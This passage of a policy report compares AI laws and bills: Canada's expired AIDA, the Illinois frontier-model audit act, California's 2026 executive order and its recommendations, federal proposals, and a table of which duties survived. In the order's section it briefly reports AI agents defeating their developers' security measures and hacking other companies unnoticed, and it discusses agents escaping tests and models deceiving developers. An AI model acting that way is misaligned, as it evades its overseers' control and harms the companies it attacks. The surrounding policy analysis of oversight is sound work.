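François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, accepted much of this criticism. On 28 November 2023 he sent the committee amendments that rewrote most of AIDA. In his covering letter, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published with the text, he wrote that stakeholders and members of Parliament had most consistently asked for more clarity.

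The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification, and the analysis of behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

The cabinet could add or delete classes, but had to consider how severe the possible harm was and whether another law already dealt with it. The Act did not cover government bodies that used AI, but it did cover companies that sold AI systems to them.

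| | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Criteria left to regulations | Seven classes, which the cabinet could change |
| General-purpose systems | No separate duties | Testing, risk reduction and an outside assessment before release |
| Who owes the duties | The "person responsible" | Model developers, sellers and operators, each with their own list |
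| What to report | Actual or likely material harm | Serious harm, or safeguards that fail to prevent it |
| Who investigates | The minister | A commissioner in the minister's department |
| Who can order a system withdrawn | The minister | The minister |

The duties for general-purpose systems were new because ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill. openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386* (2024) records Bloc Québécois member Sébastien Lemire's later statement that this had made the bill outdated as soon as the government introduced it. Before first releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable harms, take measures against them and test those measures. It would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise AI-generated content. A qualified third party would then have had to assess whether the company had complied.

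This outside assessment was stricter in some ways than the yearly audits in the final version of SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. It had to be done before release and had no threshold for computing power, cost or revenue, so a start-up with a general-purpose chatbot would have needed one just as OpenAI would. The department's guide to the amendments does not mention the assessment in its summary of the duties for general-purpose systems.

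The amendments also required operators to stop using a system that had caused serious harm, or whose safeguards against serious harm had failed, until they fixed the problem. They then had to report to the commissioner. According to the guide, this included "near misses", in which luck or outside help had prevented the harm.

Even so, the amendments specified who had duties much more clearly than what those duties were. The company selling recruitment software would now have known that AIDA applied to it, but six of the eight things it had to do before first selling a system depended on regulations. For instance, it had to assess the system's effects "in accordance with the regulations" and take "all measures prescribed by regulation". For general-purpose systems, eight of the nine requirements before first sale depended on regulations. The regulations would also have set the deadline for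 systems already on the market.

### Objections to the regulator, the process and the scope

The 2022 bill let the minister designate a senior official of his own department as AI and Data Commissioner. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the department also promotes economic development, which the guide acknowledges. The amendments let the commissioner enter business premises, test systems and order a company to pay for an independent audit, if the commissioner had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If the minister asked for an audit without such grounds, the commissioner had to refuse.

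The amendments would have made the commissioner more powerful but not independent. The commissioner would still have worked inside the department and could have delegated audits to its staff. If the minister had left the post empty, he would have exercised the commissioner's powers himself.

In April 2024 other critics sent a joint letter asking the government to withdraw AIDA for public consultation and redrafting. Brian Masse, a member of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), told the House that 23 organisations and 34 individuals had signed. They included Amnesty International's Canadian section, a public-sector union, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and a firearms research group. Groups this different probably agreed on little about AI policy beyond the need for consultation, so the letter is better evidence that they disliked the process than that they opposed any one duty.

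The committee's hearings did not fully make up for the lack of consultation. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024) counts 69 witnesses: 20 from industry, 18 scholars, 17 lawyers and 14 government officials. It has no category for civil society groups, although some of the lawyers and scholars may have spoken for them.

Businesses mainly objected that they could not tell what the bill covered or how it would fit with foreign rules. AI developers also feared being held responsible for what happened after they sold a system. The amendments addressed this fear by giving sellers and operators separate duties.

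The longer list made the bill clearer, but it also gave opponents something specific to attack. In April 2024 a member complained, in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, that the amendments were "still very vague" and would let the department go well beyond correcting bias on social media. The member was objecting to the class on online content, which the 2022 bill had not mentioned.

### Stuck behind a privacy tribunal

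Opposition parties had wanted to separate the AI and privacy parts from the start. After a ruling by the Speaker, the House voted on them separately in April 2023 and approved both, by 205 votes to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). But they went to committee as a single bill. That June the Conservatives moved to divide it into three, according to the text of the motion on openparliament.ca. The government refused, and its spokesman Kevin Lamoureux later argued that a split might prevent one part from passing.

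The committee stage began badly when Champagne announced amendments on 26 September 2023 without supplying their text. Two days later, opposition members stopped a hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner's opening remarks to demand the wording (IT World Canada, *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills*). In October, Masse called the process "a train wreck for no reason" (Tech Newsday, *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*). The committee agreed to wait longer for the AIDA text, which left witnesses about eleven weeks to comment on it before the hearings ended in February 2024.

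Members then began reviewing the bill clause by clause, starting with privacy. AIDA was in clause 39, and they never got past clause 2. The government wanted a new tribunal to impose privacy penalties, while the Conservatives and the NDP wanted the Privacy Commissioner to impose them directly. By Mondaq's count, the committee considered 11 amendments. Masse put the total number of amendments at more than 240, so at the spring's pace the committee would have needed over 200 meetings to finish.

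The government and the opposition blamed each other for the bill's slow progress. A Conservative motion accused Liberal members of filibustering, or talking to prevent a vote, at five of the ten spring meetings. Opposition members could outvote the Liberals by six to five, which gave the government a reason to delay. Champagne said the opposition had been slowing the bill for over a year, and Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal on the committee, denied that his questions were a filibuster. But Lamoureux conceded that December that government members had taken part, telling the House that the filibuster was "not just government members but opposition members".

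The last meeting on the bill, on 26 September 2024, lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Time stamps in the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2024) indicate that members spent less than five minutes on clause 2 before a Conservative turned to subsidies for electric-car batteries. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that they ended the meeting arguing about who had delayed the bill. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Masse doubted that they could reach the AI part and get it through the Senate even if Parliament ran its full term.

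In November the committee confirmed that it would not return to the bill before February 2025. On 10 December, Masse asked the House to let the committee split the bill, but time ran out after 45 minutes of debate. Less than four weeks later, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued until March, which ended the bill.

### What an expired bill can show

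Prorogation ended both the privacy and AI parts of the bill. The House had voted on AIDA only once, supporting it by a margin of more than 90 votes. The EU's AI Liability Directive never reached a final vote either, but governments had put their objections to particular clauses in writing. Canadian legislators never examined AIDA's clauses in the same way, so nobody knows whether the outside assessment or the duty to stop a dangerous system would have survived.

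The slow committee stage suggests that the government was willing to put AIDA at risk to keep the tribunal, a feature of privacy law. Champagne had written that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now", but his party kept negotiating when it could have removed the main obstacle by giving up the tribunal. Ministers may still have cared about AIDA and thought they had time, because an election was not due until October 2025.

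The government's choices after the bill died are better evidence. The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced both the privacy and AI parts. In June 2026 they brought back privacy reform as a separate bill, C-36, which Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use* (2026) describes as long promised, but they did not bring back AIDA. Both parts had died on the same day, so the calendar cannot explain why only one returned.

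This suggests that AIDA was politically fragile as a package, but it is unclear which of its duties made it fragile. The new government may have disliked the outside assessments, or it may have thought the draft too discredited to reuse. Privacy reform also had a longer history, since an earlier version had died in 2021.

Part of AIDA's subject matter returned in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that voluntary action by digital services had not kept up with online harms, and that AI chatbots sometimes give unsafe responses in sensitive situations. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content, and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first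 step'* (2026). Like the new laws in Connecticut and New York, the bill focuses on children.

It would also create a Digital Safety Commission that is separate from the minister's department and oversees privacy as well. The commission could issue binding orders and fine companies up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, promised "billions of dollars in fines", but at 3 per cent a company would need revenue of more than $33 billion to face a $1 billion fine. The commission was still a proposal in September 2026.

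For the most capable models, the government has relied on research and diplomacy. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that on 10 November Solomon called the danger of a system that "goes rogue" a real concern. He pointed to another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies model testing and incident reporting, and to a proposed international Technology Stability Board, but did not mention a general AI law. Funding an institute places no duty on companies, whereas AIDA's amendments would have required them to test their systems and report serious incidents.

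Bill C-34 may repeat one of AIDA's problems. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it "an important first step" but told the Canadian Press that its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. May had made a similar point about AIDA three years earlier.

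## Illinois and California in 2026: dropped obligations return

In 2025, legislators in California and New York each removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from a bill on frontier models. Illinois enacted such a requirement in 2026, ten months after California dropped its own. That September, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the audit and shutdown duties in SB 1047, asked his officials how California might impose both. California has so far enacted only rules for auditors.

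### What the Illinois auditor must check

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires audits only for large frontier developers, which Illinois defines as California does, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers use the time to run a trial audit.

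DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the auditor checks compliance with only one section of the act. That section requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor need not examine it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements, which the developer need not adopt.

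Suppose a developer's framework promises five tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons before each release, but the developer runs only three. Its public report might summarise the results without mentioning the missing tests. The auditor can demand all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so it could compare the framework with the test records and report the gap. But if the framework had promised only three weak tests and the developer had run them, the auditor would have no deviation to report. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

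The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report on request. The Illinois act exempts any full reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the General Assembly apparently expected officials to obtain some.

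The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court treated each year as one violation, a developer that skipped the audit three years in a row could owe $7 million. That is less than half a per cent of three years' revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Bad publicity would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

### Why the audit passed in Illinois

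The legislature passed the bill quickly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed her first amendment on 11 May, and the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May.

The audit was the main point of dispute. TechNet, which had also opposed SB 1047, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote. Its chief executive told WIRED that companies would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in the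 text to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor.

Edly-Allen responded with amendments that drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it had to include and how to protect confidential information. They moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the act gave private citizens no right to sue. Curran became a chief co-sponsor on the day of the House vote. He had objected to a gap in the drafting that the sponsor could fill without giving up the audit.

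Legislators also checked whether anyone could do the audits. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said in Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that both small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do them. Checking whether a company followed its written procedures is closer to an accounting firm's usual work than judging whether a model is dangerous, so the audit's narrow scope probably made it easier to defend. California's sponsors had also worried in 2025 that the auditing industry was young, and they proposed a 2030 start, but their audit requirement was still dropped.

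Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The audit applies only above a revenue threshold of $500 million, which addresses most of this objection, though he argued that AI companies would soon commonly earn that much. He also warned that small firms adapting large open-source models could count as frontier developers. He may be right, because the definition includes the computing power used in the original training. But such a firm would only have to produce a short report on its model and give notice of any serious incident, and would not need an audit.

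OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, though Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told WIRED that the company had never supported the shield. In April, a colleague of Lehane's told an Illinois Senate committee that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a "de facto national direction of travel". By May, Lehane was describing a strategy of passing similar laws in several states. Most of SB 315 fit that strategy, because it repeated duties that large developers already had, or would soon have, in California and New York.

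Kudon complained that the audit requirement broke an understanding that all three states would begin with the same framework. Governor Hochul had used much the same argument to cut New York's RAISE Act back to California's text. Governor Pritzker of Illinois did not take up the argument, and said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing the bill.

The audit requirement that California dropped in September 2025 was very similar to Illinois's, so its content can hardly explain why only Illinois's passed. The political circumstances had changed, and legislators had more evidence of danger. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. At the signing, Didech cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's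 Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. The effects of these warnings and of OpenAI's support are hard to separate because both came in the same few months.

Illinois also adopted California's whistleblower rules, a protection that New York had dropped. DLA Piper observes that where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger version. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, thought the requirements were still modest. He asked whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or "get locked in as the long-term norm".

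A clause in the Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule has equivalent or stricter requirements for audits and incident reports. This gives the audit some protection against a weaker federal substitute, though Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### The incidents behind California's order

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026, less than two years after he vetoed SB 1047. The order cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. It also describes AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months.

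The order names no companies, but the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) mentions an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

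Existing reporting rules cover such attacks poorly. Under the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, which follows California's, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. An agent could escape from a test and break into another company's servers without hurting anyone. The developer might still have to report it under the rule on models that deceive their developers, or if the damage exceeded $1 billion, but otherwise it would not have to.

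The incidents are a plausible reason for the timing of Newsom's order. They explain less about Illinois, where legislators voted almost four months earlier and the House sponsor gave different examples. Newsom also had a political motive. Lost Coast Outpost describes him as widely expected to run for president, and in his announcements he contrasts California's action with President Trump's inaction.

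### What the order does

The order creates no shutdown mechanism and places no new duty on developers. It told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, after considering whether they were technically feasible and likely to work. The agency had to consider at least four:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits
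- having safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- adding loss-of-control events to the incidents that developers must report

The order also set deadlines for carrying out two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813, sponsored by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which will review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence.

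An organisation certified under SB 813 could therefore examine whether a model is dangerous even though its developer kept its promises, which the Illinois audit does not cover. But the law does not appear to require developers to hire such an organisation, since Newsom would otherwise have had little reason to ask for advice on requiring it. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria, so the first certified organisations are unlikely to start work before the middle of that year.

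SB 813, as McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have encouraged developers to volunteer for certification by giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The order's one-sentence description of the enacted law mentions only certification, reviews and recommendations. Legislators may have dropped the defence, though the description is weak evidence of that. If they did, developers have less reason to seek a review that no law requires.

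### The November recommendations

Newsom published the agency's recommendations, none of which is law, on 18 November, two days after they were due to reach him. The agency had consulted four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals, and Lost Coast Outpost lists others.

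| Duty | Earlier loss in California | Enacted in Illinois | Recommended in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Veto of SB 1047, then a cut from SB 53 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Veto of SB 1047 | None | Developers show they can do it, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours in SB 1047, 15 days in SB 53 | 72 hours | 48 hours |
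| Whistleblower protection | Removal of contractors from SB 53 | Employees who deal with incident risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Safety standards | Removal of SB 1047's separate regulator | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum |

The shutdown proposal goes further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model but gave officials no emergency power to order a shutdown. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state would use the new power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The power would work best for a model running on the developer's own servers. An order to the developer could not stop stolen copies or copies the developer had already published for download.

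The agency tried to address a weakness that remains in the Illinois law, which is that auditors depend for work on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The agency recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical competence. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that companies could no longer pick their own.

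The most novel recommendation from Newsom's officials would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The nearest precedent for limiting how companies develop models is the first draft of SB 1047, which would have barred developers from starting to train a model if the risk was unreasonable. Legislators removed that clause before the bill reached Newsom.

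Safety groups praised the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the self-improvement proposal a ban, although the governor's summary mentions only a power to cap self-improvement. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI and could gain work if audits became mandatory, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Anthropic welcomed the report's discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

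Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but he did not commit to every recommendation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, which will go through the same committees that removed the audit from SB 53.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have also taken up duties that the states dropped. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in force. An Illinois audit could therefore continue under any of them.

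Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about releases because it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Even SB 1047 left the first decision about release to the developer. Its June 2024 version came closest to requiring government approval, since it required a certificate from a private auditor before release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions the developer did not intend. A company hacked by another firm's AI agent might then have a claim without proving that the developer intended it. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, similar to what Newsom's order had suggested with private evaluators. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require less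 of developers in advance because it contains no binding federal safety standards, but its regulator could still stop a dangerous model.

DLA Piper describes another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. It would require large frontier developers to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the federal government, for audits. This would apply nationwide an audit duty that only Illinois has enacted. Newsom's office says that President Trump has rejected calls for new AI safety regulation. If he vetoed one of these bills, Congress could enact it only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

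## Which obligations were lost first, and which survived

The table below compares ten laws and bills across the eight classes of obligation. Each cell shows what happened to a duty between an early text and the last one. "Strengthened" includes duties that drafters added later, and "restored" means that one state enacted a duty others had dropped. For bills that never became law, the cell shows what had happened to the duty by the time the bill ended. Canada's column follows the government's 2023 amendments, which the parliamentary committee never voted on. The EU AI Act's entry for shutdown covers only general-purpose models.

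| Class | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Colorado's AI Act | EU AI Act | EU liability directive (withdrawn) | Virginia HB 2094 (vetoed) | Canada's AIDA (expired) | New York's notice bill (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Strengthened | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Never proposed | Kept | Kept | Weakened |
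| Reporting incidents | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Kept | Removed | Partly postponed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Kept | Never proposed |
| Internal risk management and impact assessment | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Postponed | Never proposed | Kept | Strengthened | Never proposed |
| Outside audit | Strengthened | Removed | Removed | Restored | Never proposed | Postponed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Strengthened | Never proposed |
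| General duty of care, or ban on unsafe release | Weakened | Never proposed | Removed | Never proposed | Removed | Strengthened | Never proposed | Kept | Strengthened | Never proposed |
| Shutdown capability | Weakened | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed |
| Civil liability to victims | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Strengthened | Never proposed | Kept | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed |
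| Regulators and penalties | Weakened | Weakened | Fines weakened, regulator added | Kept | Weakened | Regulator strengthened, some fines weakened | Never proposed | Kept | Strengthened | Fines strengthened |

The table omits Texas and Connecticut because their changes affect only a few of the classes. Texas replaced a duty of care with a ban on intentional discrimination, and Connecticut passed a disclosure duty for employers a year after a broader one failed. The table also leaves out changes to which companies a law covers, although these can matter as much as changes to the duties.

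### Duties of care and duties to publish

Nine of the ten texts contained a duty to publish or disclose information, and lawmakers did not remove it entirely from any of them. General duties of care and general bans on unsafe release survived much less often. Lawmakers rewrote four bills that contained one, removing it from the RAISE Act, Colorado's act and the Texas bill, and relaxing the standard in SB 1047.

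Whether internal risk management survived depended on the type of law. It lasted in all four American texts on frontier models, but Colorado abolished it for high-risk systems and the EU postponed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes, and found that all nine include writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. That is a fair summary of the frontier laws up to the spring of 2026, though the audit in Illinois does not fit it well.

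### Where the pattern fails

Lawmakers were not especially likely to drop new regulators. California's legislators deleted the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, but New York gained an oversight office in the same deal that removed the release ban. The EU also expanded the powers of its AI Office, and Canada's government proposed a stronger commissioner.

Lawmakers cut the size of fines more readily than the power to fine a company before anyone is hurt. SB 1047 lost most of that power in August 2024, but SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law all have it. In both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. In New York's notice bill, legislators instead raised the fines while softening the duty.

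Too few of the texts include civil liability to judge whether it tends to survive. The EU withdrew its directive before legislators had amended it. Colorado's was the only legislature in the table to rewrite a law's liability provisions, and it made them somewhat stricter by adding a rule to the replacement law that divides responsibility for discrimination between developers and deployers.

Incident reporting requirements were less secure than publication requirements. Colorado abolished its version, a duty to tell the attorney general about discrimination. California and New York narrowed the definition of an incident, and the EU in effect delayed reporting for high-risk systems. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, reverses the expected order. According to CSIS, it requires outside audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

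Audits had the most varied record of any class of obligation. Legislators made the audit requirement in SB 1047 stricter, removed audits from the next two frontier bills, and then enacted an audit requirement in Illinois. At the end of 2025, audits would have seemed among the obligations most likely to be dropped, but six months later that judgment would have needed revising.

Whistleblower protection, which falls outside the eight classes, is another awkward case because its low cost to companies did not guarantee its survival. CSIS describes it as highly effective and cheap, and nearly every framework CSIS compared included some form of it, but New York's legislators cut it from the RAISE Act.

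### No common order of loss

The order in which duties were removed varied between bills. New York's legislators cut the audit and the whistleblower section before they passed the RAISE Act, and the governor's rewrite removed the release ban half a year later. In SB 1047, legislators cut the separate regulator and most fines for violations that caused no harm, but kept the audit and the release ban. Colorado removed all its lost duties in a single bill, so they show no order.

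SB 53 lost its audit requirement and nine-tenths of its maximum fine in the same round of amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the sponsor had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponents had prompted which cuts. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Senator Wiener's communications director attributed the changes to talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions" when the newspaper asked who had been involved in individual edits.

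Counting the duties lost when whole bills failed gives a very different result from counting amendments. It makes disclosure duties look more fragile than a duty of care or a ban on harmful systems, mostly because nearly every bill has a disclosure duty. SB 1047, Virginia's bill, Canada's bill and New York's notice bill all had one when they failed, but only the first three also had one of the stricter duties.

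### Bills that ran out of time

An AI bill can also fail without anyone defeating it, which prominent cases can obscure. The content-labelling study by Fábrega and colleagues included many bills that attracted little attention, because it found them through keyword searches of legislative databases. Of its 43 documents, 32 came from state legislatures, ten from Congress and one, the AI Act, from the EU. Six of the state bills and the AI Act became law, but none of the federal bills did.

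That is a success rate of 16 per cent for documents that mostly concern disclosure, the class with the best record in the table. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which nearly 150, or about 12 per cent, became law. On these figures, bills that required only a label were not much more likely to become law than other AI bills.

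Most of the 36 failed bills lapsed. Fábrega and colleagues identify one that a governor vetoed, Louisiana's S 97. They report official objections only for that bill, citing the First Amendment and a need to study generative AI further. A bill that lapsed may have no recorded objection to any of its duties.

A lapsed bill may still have had opponents. Legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they can let one expire to spare their members a difficult choice, much as Connecticut's House did with SB 2. The study classifies what the bills contained but doesn't cover why each one stalled, so its figures show how often bills die without a decision on their content, but not how many of those bills would have passed with more time.

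### Copied texts

The ten cases in the table are also not fully independent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, moved towards transparency and away from liability partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Dunne says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set". Once New York had adopted California's text, a duty missing from SB 53 was likely to be missing from the RAISE Act too, regardless of how much support it had in New York.

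The people involved also overlapped. CSIS notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report on which SB 53 was based. Many of the same civil society groups took part on both continents, and largely the same companies objected.

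Lawmakers rewrote seven bills in the table that had a disclosure duty and four, counting the Texas one, that had a general duty of care or release ban. They removed three of these eleven duties, all from the second group. By a rough calculation, the chance of this result would have been about 1 in 41 if they had picked the three at random, which looks like good evidence of a real difference between the two groups.

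But New York's loss came partly from copying California's choices, and leaving out the RAISE Act raises the chance to 1 in 12. The Texas bill borrowed heavily from Colorado's act, so the two could reasonably count as one case, and leaving out Texas as well raises the chance to 1 in 4. These figures also depend on the cases being a fair sample, but the cases are the ones that drew the most publicity and probably the most opposition.

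### Bargaining chips and duties nobody proposed

Sponsors may include some provisions because they expect to give them up. Suppose a senator wants a maximum fine of $1 million but writes $10 million into the bill because she expects opponents to bargain. If the final law sets the maximum at $1 million, she has the fine she wanted, but a comparison of the drafts would show a cut of 90 per cent. The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also fell by 90 per cent, and we cannot tell from the drafts whether the sponsors expected to keep the larger sum.

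Sponsors are less likely to have included some duties in order to trade them away. MultiState notes that outside review and employee protection were two of the four demands in the memo that introduced the RAISE Act. Legislators cut both within three months, but a sponsor who planned to give them up would probably not have featured them so prominently.

The opposite problem is harder to correct, because a duty that nobody dares to propose can't be counted as deleted. "Never proposed" fills 32 of the table's 80 cells, including 17 of the 20 for shutdown and civil liability. In some cases the duty would have made no sense in that law, such as a shutdown duty in a bill requiring a one-line notice. In others, drafters probably left the duty out because they expected it to fail, which would make it more fragile than its record of removals suggests.

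Legislators had no liability clause to delete from SB 53 because its sponsor, Wiener, had already ruled one out. When he announced the bill's expanded text in 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, he presented the absence of liability as a selling point, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. MultiState contrasts this with SB 1047, although that bill relied on the attorney general to sue and did not give victims a new right to claim compensation.

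Licensing appears even less in the legislative record. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but none of the American frontier bills in the table would have required developers to get government permission before releasing a model. CSIS also reports that EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power for general-purpose models, or duties on companies that supply computing power, even though some members of the Parliament wanted strict rules. SB 1047 contained versions of both. A table of only European texts would leave the shutdown row blank, and a reader might wrongly infer that nobody objected to such a duty.

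### Surviving in name

A duty can stay in a law but lose most of its force. In SB 53, little remains of the audit requirement except that developers must say whether they used outside evaluators. The September 2025 amendments also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports, and only state officials now receive summaries of them. Another amendment excused false statements about risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

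California's law on training data, AB 2013, went further in this direction. It requires generative AI developers to publish information about the data used to build their systems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill from its introduction in January 2024. Early revisions broadened it to cover personal information and statistics about the datasets. Opponents then argued that the bill was technically difficult, used vague terms and did too little to protect trade secrets.

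In response, a committee changed the required disclosure from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Later amendments allowed developers to give general ranges for the number of data points, added exemptions for uses such as operating aircraft, and limited the bill to generative AI. The publication duty stayed in the bill throughout, so it would count as "weakened" in the table, but that word understates how much its requirements were reduced.

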